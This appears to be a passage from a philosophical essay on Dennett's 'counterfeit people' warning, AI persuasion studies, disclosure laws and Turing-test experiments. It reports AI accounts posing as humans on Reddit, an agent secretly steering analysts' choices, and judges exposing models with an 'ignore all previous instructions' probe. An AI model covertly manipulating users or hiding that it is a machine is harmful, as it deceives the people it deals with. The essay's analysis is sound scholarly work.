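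The effect may be small partly because people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. A one-point shift could also matter in a close election if a company produced it in all its users at once, and Dennett feared that kind of concentrated control. Still, the result counts against his picture of citizens who are helpless once the conversation begins. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive powers measured in studies have not shown up outside them, though political campaigns are trying. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns that used AI to text voters before the midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them.

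Geoff Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes studies that made a comparison neither experiment did, between people who believed they were talking to a human and people who believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote all the replies. At least on such minor questions, the model was less persuasive when it passed as human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

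Labels seem to have little effect on how persuasive written messages are. Vladimir Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved their opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

Warning people about what the AI is trying to do looks more promising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on British policy issues, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation helped. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to change their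 minds did not detectably weaken its effect. If Dennett's devices flashed only "fake", they would protect people from being deceived about who was talking, but perhaps not from being persuaded.

### Whose fear, and fear of what?

Danaher doubts that manipulation fully explains the alarm. Several studies of AI at work found that it helped less skilled workers most, and a couple found that it hardly helped highly skilled ones. This pattern erodes an advantage that people with advanced degrees have, and Danaher includes himself among them. He suspects that their fear of losing status partly drives the talk of counterfeit people, which may distract from the economics.

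An argument about motives can't show that a warning is false, and Danaher grants that Dennett's concerns about manipulation and freedom still stand. He also concedes that the biggest winners may be the companies that own the technology, which is close to what Dennett feared. The studies he relies on are about AI as a tool. An assistant that helps a junior employee write a better report doesn't have to pass as a human being, so Dennett's ban wouldn't apply to it.

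The philosopher Tim Sommers objected that the harms Dennett listed do not require personlike AI. Danaher agrees, and the persuasion experiments mostly support them. So does a trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyzed data with an AI coding agent that did not pretend to be a person. The researchers had secretly assigned the agent a preference between two defensible options at each of several decisions. The practitioners chose the option the agent preferred 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices.

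Sommers's objection is much weaker against the claim about trust. A biased search engine can mislead people, but it gives them no reason to wonder whether the people they write to are real. Reddit users who learned about the Zurich accounts had such a reason, even if no comment had ever changed their minds. A fake crowd can also mislead people about what their fellow citizens think, even if none of its members is especially persuasive. Dennett's case would have been stronger if he had based it on trust and treated manipulation as a separate problem with its own remedies.

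### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes nearest to what Dennett asked for. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people are told when they are dealing directly with one, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, though in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to begin marking output. The Act does not provide for prison sentences, but companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

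California has several narrower laws. Its bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A law of this kind would not have covered the Zurich accounts, which were not trying to sell anything or influence votes. Since January 2026, a second law has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours. Users injured by a violation can sue. California's watermarking law covers images, video and audio, but not text.

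None of these laws bans making an AI that can pass as human. They require disclosure, and California's bot law punishes certain deceptive uses. The AI Act prohibits some systems outright, including those that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, but that prohibition applies whether or not the system seems human.

### The calls of 2026

Two well-known writers took up Dennett's cause in 2026 because they thought such laws were too weak or too few. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that Dennett sent him the manuscript the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Marcus thinks the case has become more urgent since then, partly because anyone can now fake a person's appearance on video for almost nothing. The law in his title would ban impersonation,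 and a company could obey it while still building humanlike systems.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth went further in Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (October 7, 2026). He was responding to Griffin, a video avatar made by the San Francisco company Tavus, which listens, interrupts and gestures in real time. Tavus' *Griffin* page reports that 48 per cent of people who spoke to it on live video calls took it for a real person. Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, puts this at 26 out of 54 people, in one-minute calls. The company's previous system had fooled 2.4 per cent. The test was very restricted and the sample small, but the callers could see a face and hear a voice, and many scams need no more than a minute.

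Tavus has so far given the avatar only to a few trusted testers, because people mistake it for a human, and is building in a compulsory disclosure before any wider release. That might satisfy Article 50 but not Seth, who thinks nobody should be allowed to create fake people and send them out into the world. He quotes Dennett's paragraph on democracy at length, and could not think of one legitimate situation in which people should be unable to tell an avatar from a person. But labels would not prevent some of the harms he describes. He worries that parents who keep a digital copy of a dead daughter will be unable to grieve for her, and those parents would already know they were talking to a copy.

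## Whether the defense and the warning conflict

In 1985 Dennett argued that anything that passes a well-run, unrestricted Turing test thinks. In 2023 he wrote that the AI industry was making products that would trick even the most skeptical questioners, and he called those products counterfeits. But a machine that can trick those questioners appears to have passed the test. Dennett would then have to call the same machine both a genuine thinker and a fake, and want engineers imprisoned for building something that met his own standard for thinking.

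Dennett knew that both arguments traced back to Turing. In *The Atlantic* he called it a "terrible irony" that the craze for fooling people had grown out of Turing's "innocent proposal". Earlier, in a 1985 essay quoted by Firschein, he had called it a "sad irony" that philosophers had used the test to prolong the quarrels Turing wanted to end. By 2023 his complaint was that engineers had treated the test as a goal to build toward.

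The conflict stayed hidden partly because Dennett never expected a machine to pass the test. When a 2004 collection reprinted his essay, he summarized it as showing how huge the task was, and "hence how unlikely it is that any computer will ever pass it". As long as no machine could pass, he could praise the test without committing himself to any claim about an actual machine. After admitting in 2023 that he had not foreseen language models, he told Tufts Now that even some of their developers had no idea they would get so good so fast.

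### What machines have done in the game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game with a judge, a human witness and a machine. The judge typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then said which was the human. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They knew that one witness was an AI. Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human at these rates, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

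| Machine | With a persona (per cent) | Without a persona (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21 |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23 |

The persona was a set of written instructions for the model to act like a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. When GPT-4.5 had these instructions, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The undergraduate judges could have asked about campus life, but they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games.

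These figures are odd as a measure of thought, though. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers gave it a different character to play, although its abilities hadn't changed. ELIZA, a program with no knowledge of the world, did about as well as GPT-4o, a language model that can discuss almost any subject. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic and they thought an AI wouldn't be. The scores seem to depend heavily on what people expect an AI to sound like.

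Jones and Bergen argue that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than a real person. But this follows only if the judges test for more than superficial qualities, and few of them did. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions, but they seldom tried either. Dennett had called the unrestricted test strong enough if judges used it well, but this test was restricted and most of the judges used it badly.

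Jones and Bergen suggested trying longer games and expert judges. The experiment comparing Dennett with a chatbot trained on his writings had expert judges, but no conversation. The chatbot was a version of GPT-3, an early language model. Schwitzgebel (2022) reported in *Results* that participants tried to pick Dennett's answer to each question from a set of five, the other four written by the chatbot, so guessing would get two out of ten right on average. Twenty-five experts on Dennett averaged 5.1, though Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected at least eight. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog averaged 4.8. Prolific participants, who answered only five questions, averaged 1.2, barely above the one expected by chance. Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, and he had no doubt that the experts would soon have identified the program if they could have questioned it.

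The experts did worst on the question of whether anyone could ever build a robot with beliefs. Only five of the 25 picked Dennett's answer. He had said that today's smart machines, "thank goodness", have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them. Eleven chose an answer by the model, that some robots already have beliefs. Their mistake is understandable, since Dennett had spent decades attributing beliefs to chess computers. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still regarded chess computers as agents of a very limited kind.

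Another experiment used judges who knew the person being imitated. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the lead author, and gave it more than 400,000 messages from his private conversations. Twenty friends, who had known him for between two and 13 years, chatted with him and with the system for up to ten minutes and had to say which was him. Thirteen chose correctly. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the experiment doesn't establish that his friends could tell the difference. Asked afterwards, only six said they had suspected that an AI was involved. Some noticed too many emojis, and one said the real man would have pushed back when insulted.

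This too was a restricted test. The players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions that would have settled the matter at once. The friends were also looking for another friend pretending to be him, which is a different task from looking for a machine.

None of these experiments is the test Dennett defended. They also don't show that machines would fail it, because developers have since released much stronger models.

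### Training on human text

The quick-probe assumption raises a separate difficulty, which would remain even if a model won a long game against hostile experts. *The flawed Turing test* imagines a visitor who questions some pupils and is impressed, then learns that the principal expected the questions and that the school has taught nothing but eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas for three years. The pupils know something, but their answers are no longer a guide to their general education. Similarly, an AI built to track rats across a city that happened to pass the Turing test would be much better evidence of intelligence than a system built to pass it.

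Language models resemble these pupils in one respect. Their training text includes so much human conversation that it contains questions similar to most of those a casual judge would think of. In 1985, a program that could handle the parade-permit sentence would probably have needed general knowledge about committees and protests. A program can now get such a sentence right because its training text included many like it. A short sample of good conversation is therefore weaker evidence than Dennett supposed.

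But the school in the story taught three subjects, and language models train on nearly everything people write about. Drilling that broad begins to resemble an education. People also use these models to write software and do mathematics, so Dennett was largely right to expect that a machine able to converse would be able to do much else. Those other abilities are still hard to infer from a chat, so anyone who wants to know whether a model has them has to test them. A judge who wants to learn much from conversation has to invent questions that the training text is unlikely to have covered.

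### Turing's test as a trap

Dennett had begun to connect the test with deception before the chatbots arrived. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a magazine version of his essay "What Can We Do?", Dennett (2019) suggested that Turing's brilliant idea had perhaps "lured us into a trap". Turing had challenged people to fool the judges, and AI developers had responded with "cutesy humanoid touches" that hide how far a system is from being a person. Dennett wanted people to condemn these touches as false advertising. He also wanted to hold anyone morally and legally accountable for encouraging too much trust in a system, because people were starting to make life-or-death decisions on advice from programs whose workings nobody could follow.

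In 2019 Dennett repeated the warning from the end of his 1985 essay and added a legal remedy. He proposed licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a license, an operator would have to pass an "inverted Turing test", which tests whether the judge can find the system's gaps and weaknesses. Dennett thus kept the hostile questioning that he had always thought essential, but changed its purpose from establishing that a machine could think to establishing that a human being knew where the machine would fail.

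### The skilled judge and the unwary user

The inverted test suggests one way to reconcile the two positions. Rapaport uses a distinction from Dennett's 2023 memoir between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A machine passes the test Dennett defended only if it survives aggressive probing. A counterfeit person only has to get through friendly conversation, usually with someone who doesn't suspect it is a machine. A program could therefore fool millions of people and still fail the test.

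What Dennett wrote in 2023 makes this hard to accept as his view. He wrote that the products would trick the most skeptical questioners, and that even experts find it almost impossible not to treat a fluent talker as a person. If skeptics and experts both fail, it is unclear who the skilled judge would be. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made people consistently better at spotting them. One can answer that skepticism isn't the same as skill. A judge who thinks to try overriding a program's instructions has an advantage, and others could learn to do this. But Dennett was uneasy about such training. He called the capacity to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent", and thought many people would find it morally repugnant to cultivate.

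The distinction explains existing cases, but it would stop helping if a machine survived aggressive probing. That machine would count as thinking by Dennett's 1985 standard, and his 2023 proposal makes no exception for machines that meet it.

### A thinker that is not a person

Dennett could also say that such a machine would think without being a person. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, a 2023 blog post, explains why he needed such a reply. He had argued for decades against the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings observably identical to conscious humans but without consciousness. He held that if nothing observable distinguishes the two, there is no difference. The blogger gave these arguments and the *Atlantic* essay to Claude 2, a chatbot made by Anthropic, and it produced the obvious objection that Dennett had left himself no ground for calling an AI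 fake if it behaves just like a person.

The charge is hasty, because a zombie matches a human being in everything, including the workings of the brain, while a chatbot matches one only in what it types. Still, this defense is awkward for Dennett, who had argued that typed conversation was enough to show that something thinks. After corresponding with him, the blogger concluded that Dennett allowed for conscious beings that are not persons.

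Dennett had already drawn this distinction in his 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood", which discusses six requirements for being a person. A person is rational, has beliefs and desires that others can ascribe to it, is treated by others as an agent, can treat them the same way in return, can use language, and is self-conscious. A chess computer comes close to meeting the first three. The other three are much harder to meet. Treating others as agents requires beliefs about their beliefs, and self-consciousness, as Dennett understood it, requires the ability to reflect on one's own desires and want to change them. He thought all six were necessary but doubted that any list could be sufficient, because he regarded personhood as an ideal that human beings only approximate.

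Yet a machine that passed the unrestricted test would meet a good part of Dennett's own standards for being a person. To deceive a hostile judge for long, it would have to keep track of what the judge believed about it and what the judge thought it was trying to do.

In 2019 Dennett offered a firmer dividing line. He had asked students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought ordinary robots could not, because, like Superman, they are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Prison would hardly trouble a robot, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had saved its software. He added that human morality would change too if people could make weekly backups of themselves. Someone who dived off a high bridge on Saturday could be restored on Sunday from Friday night's backup.

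Superman is a strange example, because few readers doubt that he is a person or that he keeps his word. Dennett also noted that small children cannot sign binding contracts, and nobody thinks children are counterfeit people. A court might make a robot vulnerable by ordering the deletion of every copy, or by seizing money it had put down as a bond. Dennett expected a cunning machine to get around any weakness its designers built in, but that is a forecast about engineering. His argument is a good reason not to let today's AI systems make promises in their own name, but it doesn't show that nothing digital could ever be a person.

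It may be enough for the systems Dennett was warning about. When one of the Zurich accounts described a personal trauma, readers assumed that somebody had suffered and could answer for the story. Nobody had suffered, so "counterfeit" is a fair word whether or not the program could think.

### Banknotes and wine

The comparison with money raises a separate problem. A forged banknote may match a real one down to the last fiber, but it is still counterfeit because the central bank did not issue it. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, however, Dennett (1994) had attacked judging minds by their origin in this way. He used the term "origin chauvinism" for the view that a thing's origin alone can give it some mysterious extra worth. A perfect imitation of Château Plonque, he wrote, is as good a wine as the original, "counterfeit though it is".

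He then imagined an atom-for-atom duplicate of the reader, "an artifactual counterfeit of you". He thought it preposterous to deny that the duplicate would be as genuine a person as anyone born in the usual way. So in 1994 he used "counterfeit" for something he considered a person.

The duplicate is a counterfeit of a particular person, and Dennett accepted that it might have no claim to the original's belongings. He allowed that the law may distinguish things by origin to protect rights that grew out of their history. A merchant who puts the Château Plonque label on a perfect imitation of the wine commits fraud. Dennett could therefore call AI products counterfeit without saying that they lacked anything inside.

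But the analogy with money then supports only a complaint about how AI systems are labeled. It gives no reason to think that an AI lacks a mind or cannot be a person. Dennett needed evidence about what the systems can do to support those claims, and he gave some in 2019. He said that AI systems were not agents at all, because they could not be moved by reasons that someone put to them, and that they could not reflect on their own goals. He was describing the systems of the time, and he added a "yet" to the remark about reflection.

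### The wrong of concealment

The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile if Dennett's complaint is about labels. On this reading, the wrong is hiding from people that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the machine is like inside. His talk of false advertising suggests this reading, as does the fact that his ban would not cover a clearly labelled chatbot. A judge in the Turing test knows that one of the players is a machine and has agreed to be deceived, but the people who argued with the Zurich accounts had not agreed to this. One can therefore admire the test and still want to punish anyone who runs it on the public without asking.

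The 1994 paper suggests an objection. If a machine really were a person, a law that made it begin every conversation by saying it was manufactured would single it out for its origin, and Dennett had compared that way of thinking to racism. Such a law would be like making people declare their ancestry before they post on a forum, which no decent government does.

A reasonable answer is that the case for disclosure can rest on facts other than origin. Thousands of copies of an AI system can talk at once, the company that runs it can change its opinions overnight, and nobody can hold the system to a promise. People would want to know such things about a human correspondent too, just as they want to know if the seller is paying a reviewer. There would be much less reason to require a label for a future machine that had none of these features.

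Dennett objected to more than concealment. In 2019 he opposed making artificial conscious agents of any kind, including ones that told everyone what they were. He thought the world already had plenty of conscious agents and needed intelligent tools, which should have no feelings for an inept user to hurt.
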